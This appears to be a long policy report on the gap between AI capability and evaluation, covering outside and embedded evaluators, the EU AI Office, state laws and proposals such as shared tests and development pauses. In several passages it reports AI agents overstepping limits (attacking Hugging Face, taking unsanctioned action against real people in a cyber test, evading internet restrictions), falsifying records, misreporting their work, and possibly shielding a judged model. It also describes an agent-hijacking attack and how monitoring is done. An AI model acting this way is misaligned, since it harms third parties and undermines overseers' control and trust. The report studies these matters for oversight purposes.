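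Outside testers can also find flaws the developer missed. OpenAI gave the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates websites for its users. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the Center's team found two new vulnerabilities and at first thought them useless to an attacker. The team then combined them with a technique for hijacking agents, and the attack worked about half the time. An attacker could have used it to impersonate the user on other websites.

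The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR relied partly on scores from Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index when it estimated in November that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. METR could check the company's reasoning, but their agreement is weaker evidence because an error in the shared scores could have misled both.

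Outsiders have had widely varying amounts of time. METR received GPT-5 four weeks before its release in 2025. Since a time-horizon evaluation takes at least one to two weeks, that left time for some follow-up but not for designing a new test. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack initially had two days on site, and that two further invitations brought the total to six days. METR's study of Anthropic's progress lasted about 11 weeks. The longer periods were for studies of a company's internal work, so they don't show that testers now get more time before a release.

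### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic committed to hosting embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with roughly the same access as its employees. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also promised "employee-like access". Later that month six companies signed the voluntary White House accord, in which they pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", as quoted in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, the research organisation GovAI recommends continuous embedded assessments, with detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear procedure for escalating serious findings.

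Anthropic moved first, announcing on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR had begun work. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have office space, company hardware and about the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, except to customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. It also reports that Anthropic can demand narrowly defined redactions but cannot veto METR's findings, and that METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing the redacted content.

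Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for its evaluators. METR is in the highest, and the others have fewer rights. Evaluators in the middle tier can publish without permission, but Anthropic may require redactions. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need permission to publish. This tier includes SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

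OpenAI followed on 16 November with four assessors, each under different terms. Apollo Research will examine whether models could covertly work against the company, METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and Transluce will look for weaknesses in OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire will study the inside of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, but will also publish some findings.

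These arrangements fall short of Altman's promise. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo's team can talk freely only to staff OpenAI has approved in advance. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, notes that none of the four assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees at all. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no established standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors and the work they will do, but agrees that OpenAI has not kept the promise.

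Under an unusual rule in its contract, Apollo cannot publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. This should give OpenAI some reason to cooperate, because readers will see how often it refused. But they won't see what it refused to confirm, so a few refusals on important points could look minor.

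### Audits by law

The embedded programmes are voluntary, and a developer could end them. Several state measures would give outside auditing a basis in law. In California, AB 1405 proposed a public registry of AI auditors, and SB 813 proposed that the state approve private bodies to certify developers' safety practices. Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028.

Registration lets the public see who claims to be an auditor and lets a state remove those who behave badly. But registration alone doesn't stop a developer from hiring the most lenient auditor on the list. A state could do more by approving the certifying bodies and withdrawing approval from any body whose certified models later caused harm.

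An annual audit is less useful the faster its findings go out of date. If time horizons double every four months, the best models at the end of a year can complete tasks eight times as long as the best models could at the start. Over the three months between the quarterly reports that GovAI recommends, task length grows by a factor of about 1.7. An annual audit is better suited to practices that change slowly, such as who can switch off monitoring or how the company handles complaints from staff.

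### Access and evidence

The title of a 2026 Brookings article, *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence*, states the most basic objection to all these schemes. In the Hugging Face investigation, for example, three investigators had six days, but reading the 70,000 messages and files that the agents exchanged would have taken them about 49 eight-hour days at one minute each. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, said the output of the AI agents that helped them was "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand".

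Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs makes a similar point about METR's team at Anthropic. He argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people cannot audit a frontier lab and will spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. He is probably right that they cannot cover everything, but they may still be able to settle a few well-chosen questions. Apollo has set up its work at OpenAI this way. One of its four claims is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use, which a single well-documented attempt would refute. The team could not prove the claim in four months, but it could make a failure to find counterexamples informative by reporting how it searched.

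Redactions can also keep readers from seeing the evidence an evaluator had access to. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative about risk. METR could publish its main conclusions and a table of what it could and could not discuss. Outsiders can see how much is missing, but they have to trust METR's judgement on evidence that METR says had several plausible interpretations. Trusting the evaluator instead of the developer is an improvement only if the evaluator is independent.

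### Who chooses the evaluators

An evaluator that depends on the company it examines may be too lenient, which would make its approval weaker evidence of safety even if it never lies. Suppose, using invented figures, that a strict evaluator approves 95% of safe models and 20% of unsafe ones, while a lenient one approves 95% of safe models and 80% of unsafe ones. For a reader who initially thinks a model is as likely to be safe as unsafe, the strict evaluator's approval raises the probability that it is safe from 50% to about 83%. The lenient evaluator's approval raises it to only about 54%.

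METR avoids the obvious source of leniency, which is payment. It relies on donations and accepts no compensation for its evaluations, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. But AI companies give it access to and free use of their models, which it needs for its evaluations and also uses for research and engineering. Anthropic and OpenAI also choose who examines them, so an evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason to be lenient even if it takes no money.

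Control over publication adds to the pressure. METR disclosed at the top of its post on GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve it. Reuters reported in October that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. METR's record is some evidence that it resists the pressure, since Anthropic kept working with it after the critical review in May. But one organisation's record is weak evidence about others, and an evaluator that Anthropic had dropped for being too harsh would be harder to notice.

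Goodfire's independence is less clear. thezvi relays a report that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused. The refusal counts in its favour, but thezvi thinks its work for OpenAI looks a lot like contracting. Findings meant mainly for the developer's own researchers can make models safer without giving the public much information.

### Secrecy and the shortage of evaluators

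Companies have an interest in limiting what outsiders see. McCandlish defends the redactions in METR's November report by arguing that details of what drives Anthropic's speedup would help competitors go faster too, increasing the risks that worry METR. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes him accepting that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. His argument is plausible, but a company that only wanted to protect its lead would make the same one, and readers can't tell the two motives apart without seeing the redacted text.

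Evaluators also have secrets to protect. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) points out that testers who send private questions to a developer's servers may reveal them to the developer, which could then train on them. An embedded evaluator, in turn, may carry one company's secrets to another. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic withholds its models' architecture partly for this reason, and that even METR staff who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the embedded team's work.

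That precaution would matter less if there were more evaluators, but METR now works inside Anthropic and has agreed to assess OpenAI too. If its methods miss a problem, both companies' assessments will miss it. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, stresses that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (2025) proposes that national authorities accredit evaluators and that standards bodies write common protocols for them. Accreditation would keep out unqualified evaluators, but it would also reduce the number available at first, and annual audits of every large developer would need far more people than the teams of six that METR and Apollo have assigned so far.

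## Whether governments can keep up

To test AI models without depending on developers, or on evaluators the developers chose, a government needs people who can run the tests, legal power to obtain the models, and rules it can revise when the models change. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI states that traditional policymaking "has not been able to keep pace" with AI. It cites a 2025 foresight study based on 21 group sessions and 32 interviews with AI researchers. Their opinions are useful, but they don't measure how fast governments act.

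### Three different problems

The *pacing problem* is that law changes more slowly than technology. The legal scholar Gary Marchant and his co-editors made the phrase well known with *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011). Marchant saw two causes: many laws are written as if technology stands still, and legislatures, agencies and courts have become slower to adjust.

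The *Collingridge dilemma* comes from David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that change is slow and expensive. Collingridge wanted decision-makers to prefer choices they could easily reverse rather than rely on better forecasting, which he didn't expect to solve the problem.

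The evidence dilemma is the choice between acting before the evidence is in and waiting until it may be too late. If AI models stopped improving tomorrow, the pacing problem would shrink, because legislatures would catch up within a few years. The Collingridge dilemma would remain, because schools and hospitals would still be building their work around existing models before anyone understood the effects. The evidence dilemma would end once researchers had measured those effects.

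A simple calculation shows how the three are connected. Let C be the cost of a rule against a danger that turns out not to exist, H the harm from waiting if the danger is real, and p the probability that it is real. Acting now has the lower expected cost when

p > C/(C + H)

Suppose the harm from waiting if the danger is real (H) is nine times the harm from an unnecessary rule (C). A government should then act once it thinks the danger is at least 10% likely. If making the rule expire automatically cuts C to a third, the threshold falls to about 3.6%. Reversible rules, which Collingridge recommended, therefore justify acting earlier. A legislature that can respond quickly when evidence arrives has a smaller H, so it can wait longer. Better evidence changes the estimated probability that the danger is real (p).

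### What the UN panel's figures count

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI makes three claims about public capacity, but none directly measures whether a government can test a model.

The panel cites the UN Conference on Trade and Development's 2025 *Technology and Innovation Report* for the claim that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in major discussions of AI governance. The number seems to come from *Governing AI for Humanity*, a 2024 report by a UN advisory body, which counted the countries that belonged to none of seven initiatives outside the UN. It is therefore a count of memberships, and it may also be out of date because the UN has since created its own Global Dialogue on AI governance.

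The panel also reports that fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy, citing the same UN report and a 2025 journal article on human rights. Even countries with a strategy may not employ anyone who can test an AI model.

The claim about richer countries is more relevant, because they are the most likely to have testers. The panel writes that most governments in advanced economies lack the technical staff to understand rapid change and adapt their rules to it, citing a 2024 article by Huw Roberts and colleagues in *International Affairs*. The European Union's AI Office opened the same year, so the article can't show how well governments are staffed in 2026. The claim may still be true, but it needs newer evidence.

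Countries that cannot test models have to rely on tests that others designed for their own needs. According to the panel, models give unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training data, and safeguards against misuse may not fit local habits. A scam in East Africa, for example, might use a mobile money service and a local language.

### The EU AI Office

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, has the strongest legal powers over frontier models of any testing body discussed here. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) lists them in order of severity. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Office can demand documents and information from the provider of a general-purpose model. If these are insufficient, or if the Office's scientific panel warns of a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts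 to do so, with access that can extend to source code. Article 93 lets it require changes, restrict the model's availability or have it withdrawn. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Its staffing is less impressive, and the published counts measure different things.

| Date | Group counted | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Whole office, as planned at its launch | 140 |
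| Autumn 2025 | Whole office | more than 125 |
| Mid-2026 | Whole office | more than 140 |
| July 2026 | The two units that enforce the Act | 71 |
| July 2026 | The unit that evaluates models | 36 |

Bonini (2024) gives the launch plan in *The Office for Artificial Intelligence of the European Union is born*. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* gives the 2025 figure and adds that the Office meant to recruit another 35 people by the end of that year, which would have brought its staff to about 160. In mid-2026 it still had only about 140, according to a parliamentary reply by Henna Virkkunen, the responsible Commission vice-president, reported in Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The Office therefore fell behind its own hiring plan.

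Virkkunen also said that over 40 people worked in the AI safety unit. A few weeks later, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gave a lower number for the evaluation unit. Either some people had left or the two counts follow different rules.

Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that the two units have 71 people combined and that about 40 more posts are planned for 2027. If all of these are additions, the total will be about 111. Christoph cites a recommendation by the think tank Pour Demain that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, has called for at least 200 people in the two units.

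The Office's capacity to evaluate models depends at least as much on whether it can reuse tests as on how many people it has, as a calculation with invented figures for the team's time shows. If 20 of the 36 staff run evaluations for 44 weeks a year, and a full evaluation takes four people six weeks, they could examine about 36 models a year, probably enough to cover every important release. But if the Office also has to build its own tests for each evaluation, and running a test takes only a tenth of the total effort, as Apollo Research estimated, the same people could examine fewer than four.

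The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within a month of gaining the power to do so. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set of requests covered security, independent external evaluations and monitoring after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. These requests collect what developers know or say about their models, so the Office depends on developers' candour until it runs its own evaluations.

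Christoph compares this with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission opened its first proceedings under that law within months, but none of the early cases produced a fine in the first year. Platforms still began to take the rules more seriously, so a slow procedure can change behaviour. But the Commission's platform team had more people and years of experience with competition cases.

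### People without powers

The UK AI Security Institute is almost the reverse of the EU AI Office, with substantial resources but weaker legal powers. In August 2025 it had around 250 staff, about 90 of them technical. It began with £100 million, while the AI Office had €46.5 million, though these sums may cover different periods. The UK had no equivalent of the AI Act, so the institute could invite developers to submit models but couldn't compel them.

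The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation also depends on voluntary agreements. The Center found two vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, which shows that a public body without the power to compel developers can do useful work when a developer cooperates.

Even the EU relied on a developer's invitation for access to one important model. After reports about Claude Mythos, a model with strong hacking skills, members of the European Parliament complained in May 2026 that EU rules were inadequate for the security risks of such models, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs warn that EU rules are inadequate to deal with AI models*. Anthropic then offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access. Virkkunen pointed out that from August developers would have to grant the AI Office access when necessary.

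### The EU timeline

The AI Act shows how long a large law can take, and what developers release in the meantime.

| Date | Stage of the AI Act | AI models at about that time |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | The Commission proposes the Act | GPT-3 is less than a year old |
| November 2022 | Negotiations continue | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| August 2024 | The Act enters into force | GPT-4o is OpenAI's main model |
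| February 2025 | Bans on certain practices apply | Anthropic releases Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models apply | OpenAI releases GPT-5 |
| August 2026 | The AI Office can enforce those duties | GPT-6 Astra follows a month later |
| December 2027 | Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems apply | |
| August 2028 | Duties for high-risk systems inside regulated products apply | |

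Enforcement of the rules for general-purpose models began more than five years after the law was proposed. The original text had no separate rules for such models, and legislators added them during the negotiations. This is evidence of the pacing problem, since the technology changed before the law was finished, but it also shows that legislators could respond without starting again.

Part of the delay was deliberate. The Act set enforcement to begin a year after developers' duties did, and until then the AI Office could only engage with them informally. Legislators could have made that period shorter.

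The delay to the high-risk rules, which cover uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, has a different cause. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that a package of amendments known as the AI Omnibus moved these rules to the dates in the table. Christoph explains that the Commission had tied the postponement to the readiness of technical standards and of the bodies that would check compliance. The law was ready before the means of testing compliance were. This is better evidence of an evaluation gap than the number of years alone, because parliament could not have removed this cause of delay by acting faster.

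The Omnibus also gave the AI Office more to supervise, including AI systems whose developer also built the underlying model. The Office's workload therefore grew even though the high-risk duties had been postponed.

The July attack on Hugging Face came to light only days before the Office's enforcement powers began. Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators* quotes an association of small technology companies complaining that Europe's response "has been silence". Silence in July is weak evidence that the Office can't keep up, because it could not yet compel anyone to answer. Its response to later incidents will be better evidence.

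### California and New York

California moved much faster than the EU. According to *California SB 53 September 2025*, a record in the AGORA database of AI laws, the state's frontier AI law was proposed on 7 January 2025 and enacted on 29 September, a little under nine months later. That count leaves out SB 1047, a stricter bill that the legislature passed in 2024 and the governor vetoed. Measured from the introduction of that bill, the process took about 20 months, still far less than the EU needed.

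One reason for the speed is that SB 53 requires less. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, review it every year, and publish a report before they release a new model. According to Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law?*, they must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent threat to the public.

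The idea behind the law is "trust but verify", a phrase from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a study from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, presents this idea as an answer to the evidence dilemma. The state trusts companies to design their own safeguards, requires them to disclose the evidence for those safeguards, and later uses that evidence to write better policy. In the formula above, the law keeps C low while improving the estimate of p.

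But the "verify" half is weak. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law gives the state no systematic way to check compliance, so it would have to rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Ziosi and colleagues are more favourable and describe government bodies as having the power to verify companies' claims. Yet they largely concede ARI's point when they write, a year after enactment, that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluation and make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

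Officials still have to decide which companies the policy should cover, how detailed the frameworks must be, and how to sort incident reports by urgency. SB 53 became law quickly partly because it left such questions for later.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul announced in December 2025 that she had signed it, and said developers would have 72 hours to report a safety incident. California ordinarily allows 15 days, but only 24 hours for imminent threats. Hochul also announced an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to assess large developers and publish annual reports. If the state staffs it properly, this office matters more than the shorter deadline, because it makes particular officials responsible for reading what the companies send.

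Both states tie some duties to events instead of dates. If a company covered by SB 53 releases twice as many new models, it owes California twice as many reports, with no need to amend the law. This solves the pacing problem for disclosure but not for the officials, who have twice as much to read.

### Existing law

Counting AI laws arguably misses most of the law that governs AI. Fraud is illegal whether or not the fraudster uses a chatbot, and employers may not use software to discriminate. In January 2026, for example, the Commission opened an investigation of X under the Digital Services Act over sexualised images made with the Grok tool, seven months before the Commission's new powers over AI models began.

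This is a good reply to the claim that AI is unregulated until a parliament passes a law specifically about AI, but it works less well for dangers that arise inside an AI developer. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in a test that involved no customers or platform posts. Hacking laws cover such an attack, but they mainly apply after the damage is done, and they were written for people whose intentions a court can establish. They don't require a developer to test whether its agents would attack someone.

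A technology-neutral law also needs a test that works on the new technology. In *A view from DC*, Zweifel-Keegan reports that Elham Tabassi, a measurement specialist at Brookings, believes common evaluation frameworks were designed for a physical world with static, traceable variables. A regulator can apply an old product-safety rule to a toaster because the toaster behaves the same way in the laboratory and the kitchen. The rule's wording may cover an AI agent equally well, but the regulator can't assume that the agent will behave the same way in testing and in use.

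### Capability and use

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a more fundamental objection in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of products that use them, and the adoption of those products. They argue that adoption is limited by how fast people and organisations can change, especially where mistakes are dangerous. On this view, a regulator of medical AI has to keep up with how fast hospitals adopt it rather than how fast benchmark scores rise, and may have years to do so.

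The UN panel's report describes the costs, uncertain returns and resistance that slow adoption in organisations, and cites Danish data that show almost no effect of AI on employment, hours or wages. But it reports that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months and that over a billion people now use conversational AI every week. Both can be true because individuals can start using a chatbot in minutes, while a hospital has to change its procedures, train its staff and decide who is liable.

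Slow adoption therefore gives regulators more time to address some harms than others. A diagnostic tool can't harm a hospital's patients before the hospital buys it. But people can ask a chatbot about their health without a hospital adopting it, and reportedly one in four chatbot conversations concerns health or wellness. A criminal who wants help with a cyberattack needs only access to a model, and the harm at Hugging Face occurred without the model being released.

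Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore strong for AI in organisations and weak for dangerous capabilities. It makes the EU's priorities look better than its missed deadlines suggest, because the postponed duties mostly concern uses inside organisations, while the powers over general-purpose models took effect on time. However, the EU postponed those duties for reasons other than slow adoption, and companies that already use AI to screen job applicants have gained 16 months before the duties apply.

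### Bad tests in law

Acting early can also do damage if a legislature writes a poor test into a statute. If a law passed in 2024 had required coding models to reach a certain score on SWE-bench Verified, developers would have had to optimise their models for that test until the legislature amended the law, even after OpenAI, which published the test, abandoned it in 2026.

Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* praises SB 53 for avoiding this risk. The article argues that disclosure and incident reports leave room for experiments, while rigid technical requirements and approval before release would not. The AI Act avoids the risk differently, by referring to the state of the art instead of naming specific tests.

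These laws avoid requiring bad tests partly by leaving much of the choice to developers. As ARI notes, SB 53 holds companies to their own commitments, so a company can limit its obligations by promising little. It could promise to run "appropriate" tests and then argue that almost any test was appropriate. A better compromise would be a law that names the property developers have to test, such as the ability to help a novice make a weapon, and lets an agency publish a list of acceptable tests and revise it without new legislation. This would work only if the agency had people who could tell when a test had become useless.

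### Hiring and secondment

Pay is one obstacle to hiring technical staff. Transformer reports AI Office salaries between $55,000 and $120,000, while technical staff at the leading AI companies can easily earn seven figures. The Office could not match that pay. At $1 million a person, its budget of about $55 million would employ only 55 people and leave nothing for computers.

Other obstacles would cost less to remove. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), the call for the new posts, requires EU citizenship, a thorough knowledge of one EU language and satisfactory knowledge of another. The first contract lasts one year and can be extended up to six. Candidates had to express interest by 8 September 2026 for posts that will open during 2027 if the budget allows. They could therefore wait from four months to more than a year, and Transformer found that applicants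 had taken other jobs during earlier waits. The British institute can hire people of nearly any nationality for many of its technical roles and can pay more than the ordinary civil service. At least two members of the AI Office left for the institute in 2025.

The UN panel suggests technical secondments, in which an expert works for a regulator for a limited time while keeping a job elsewhere. This avoids slow hiring and spares the expert a permanent pay cut. But the regulator loses the expertise when the secondment ends, and an expert from an AI company may hesitate to offend the employer they will return to. Experts from universities or other governments' institutes are a safer choice.

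Governments and the AI companies they regulate are hiring from the same small pool of people. Since working on the Carnegie study, one member of its writing group has joined the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports under SB 53. Another has joined Anthropic, and one of the study's advisers has joined OpenAI.

The AI Office can also call on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts. The panel adds specialised knowledge that no single office is likely to have, but it cannot replace permanent staff. If each member gave ten days a year, the panel would supply 600 days of work, less than three full-time employees would.

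### Shared tests and codes that can change

Sharing tests would save governments more labour than any plausible hiring plan could add. Suppose building a test takes nine units of work and running it takes one, in line with Apollo Research's estimate. Ten governments that each build and run their own test use 100 units. If they build one test together and each run it, they use 19 units. Christoph describes an international network in which Britain, Japan, South Korea and the United States already work with the EU on common testing methods and documentation.

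If all ten governments share a test, they will all miss any danger it misses, and a developer that learns to pass it will pass in every country. The governments could spend some of the 81 units they save on a second test designed by a separate team and still keep most of the saving. The UN panel also recommends building national and regional institutes, which could add tests in local languages. Regional institutes seem better for small countries, because a country that can afford only two or three testers would struggle to cover more than one kind of risk.

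Codes of practice can keep rules current without amending a law. Officials and experts can revise the details in the EU's code for general-purpose AI while the duties in the AI Act stay the same. That fits Collingridge's preference for decisions that are easy to reverse. But the code is voluntary, and a stricter version may lose signatures. Meta, for example, had declined to sign as of May 2026, according to Christoph. The Commission has told companies outside the code to expect more requests for information, which gives them a reason to join. However, the AI Office needs staff to write those requests and read the answers.

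## Proposals for closing the gap as a whole

Renewable tests, field trials, embedded evaluators and better-staffed public institutes each repair one part of the evaluation gap. Most broader proposals would speed up evaluation, slow development, or change the burden of proof. For example, if a company wants to train a more capable model but has no good test for one of the model's dangers, evaluators could build the test faster, the company could wait until they finish, or the company could be required to show that the training is safe before it starts.

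### Faster evaluation

The most general plan is *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*. Its steps are:

1. Balance standard tests against tests adapted to local languages, cultures and uses.
2. Test throughout a system's life.
3. Build a supporting ecosystem, with qualified examiners and ways to explain results to people outside the field.
4. Fit the tests to each company's role, since a business that adapts a model needs different tests from the model's developer.
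5. Develop the tests through an efficient process that draws on views from many countries and on work already under way.

Standard tests could let a company satisfy several countries with a single set of results, even if their rules differ. But every local adaptation in step 1 makes the results harder to compare. The roadmap appears on an OECD site, with a disclaimer that it represents only its authors' views. It names no responsible body, budget or deadline, so a government could claim to be following it without changing much.

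Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) offer a more specific plan in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND. They want lasting evaluation capacity outside the frontier developers, with some tests refreshed every month, others generated at the moment of testing, and private question sets kept under strict access controls. Governments and philanthropists would pay to expand the work of METR, Epoch AI, Apollo Research and the public institutes rather than create one new permanent body. Several bodies are harder to coordinate than one, but they are less likely to all miss the same problem.

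Sarma and colleagues also think annual assessments would be too slow if AI changes quickly. They recommend that governments agree in advance on events that would make them reconsider their plans, such as AI systems completing multiweek software projects on their own. This could happen soon, since one more doubling would raise a time horizon of 40 hours to 80 hours, or two working weeks, and at recent rates a doubling takes about four months. Governments would also have to agree on how often AI systems must succeed at such projects for the event to count.

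Jake Taylor, who helped set up the US government's AI testing effort in 2023, thinks evaluation comes too late in development. In *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, Taylor (2026) compares AI development with chip-making, where a manufacturer that measures wafers after each step, instead of testing only the finished ones, learns which step went wrong and can still act. He wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to publish a public set of frontier tests alongside its classified ones, and Congress to pay for engineers who work beside the developers' teams. The public tests would start with biodefence, child safety and the provenance of synthetic material.

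The quickest measure Taylor proposes is for federal agencies to require, for every AI system they buy, evidence of which constraints the seller checked, how, and with what uncertainty. The government has validated cryptographic products since 1995, and Taylor credits this with creating a market for trustworthy ones. He now heads an AI company, Axiomatic AI, so he may have a commercial interest in such rules.

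Taylor answers the objection that public tests show an adversary what to evade by pointing out that the algorithms protecting federal systems are public too. The comparison holds for test methods but not for test questions. A public cipher stays secure because each user has a secret key, whereas a developer can train a model on a public question. Taylor's other example is mathematics, where anyone can check a machine-readable proof in minutes. That works because mathematical claims are exact, but nobody knows how to state "this model will not help a novice make a weapon" precisely enough to prove it.

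On 12 October, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) set out the challenges it sees emerging for frontier developers, the technical practices it considers most urgent, and how it would work with industry to develop them. *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps* (Daws, 2026) describes the document as technical guidance on gaps that appear during training and evaluation. Like Taylor's proposal, AISI's approach brings the evaluator into development before the model is finished.

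AISI also publishes tools that reduce the work of testing. One of them, optstop, stops repeating a test once the estimate is precise or stable enough, which can save many runs. To estimate a success rate to within five percentage points, a tester needs about 384 independent runs if the rate is 50%, but only about 138 if it is 90%. Testers could use the computing power saved by stopping early for longer runs, which matter because AISI has found that raising the limit on an agent's computing power changes its measured capability and how fast the frontier appears to move. AISI took two years to build its own testing platform, and its Engineering Playbook, which links to open-source code, helps other organisations build similar ones.

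Faster testing also creates more chances for a test to go wrong. During a routine cyber evaluation at AISI, agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI later investigated why one model, Claude Mythos 5, had pursued a supply-chain attack, which attacks targets through software they rely on. Public evaluators therefore need secure test environments as much as the companies do.

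### Models that test models

AI could relieve the shortage of expert labour, although models designed evaluations for METR's November suite and METR found none of them useful. Models already do other parts of the work. Sarma and colleagues had three language models draft most of their review, which researchers then checked and revised. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitoring system that reads a model's internal activations at every token and passes suspicious cases to increasingly powerful automated investigators. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), teams of the company's strongest models continually try to break out of its training sandboxes.

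An AI judge can improve along with the model it tests, but it can also share that model's faults. Suppose a judge catches 90% of the faults it is able to recognise, but half of the model's faults are ones the judge shares and cannot detect. The judge then catches 45% of all faults. Adding a second judge with the same blind spots raises this only to 49.5%. A second judge with none of those blind spots, and an independent 90% chance of catching any fault, would raise it to 94.5%. Judges from different developers are therefore more useful than many copies of one judge, although models trained on similar data may still have faults in common.

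Testers can look for an AI judge's blind spots by planting known faults and counting how many it finds. This doesn't test the judge on kinds of faults that nobody thought to plant, and it assumes the judge is trying to find faults. The agents in the Hugging Face attack cooperated and falsified some of their records, so a tester should at least consider that an AI judge might protect the model it is judging.

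### Slower development

In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for "common safety standards as well as limits on the rate of unchecked AI ..." in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (quoted in The Vanguard USA, *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric*, 2026).

If AI development slowed so that capabilities grew half as fast, tests would stay useful for roughly twice as long. But a second team of test-builders would also shorten the periods without a usable test, probably at a far lower cost than slowing a whole industry. Slower development is a better answer to problems that more funding cannot solve quickly, such as how to oversee a model whose written reasoning no longer reveals what it is doing.

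OpenAI's pauses had narrower aims. In August it reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release. It used the time to strengthen and attack its research environments and to extend its monitoring. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer to gather evidence from smaller runs about the model's behaviour and the safeguards. In September it paused training of its most capable models after an agent got around internet restrictions to query a public chatbot.

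Two weeks is long enough for a company to repair its own systems but not to build a new test suite. If time horizons double every four months, they grow by about 8% in two weeks, so OpenAI lost little progress in the August pause.

Pauses can also interrupt testing. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the September pause covered testing as well as training. In August, many evaluations of Astra had to wait for more secure systems, although OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to them first. Anthropic also halted many tests with internet access. These decisions protected outsiders, but the companies temporarily learned less about their models.

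OpenAI also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a *Wall Street Journal* interview in which the company's head of safety systems said the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done, and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. This is good evidence that evaluations can still change a decision. But Sam Altman called the cancellation part of the normal course of business, because users would not have liked the model. The cancellation therefore doesn't show that OpenAI would hold back a dangerous model that users wanted.

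### A common limit

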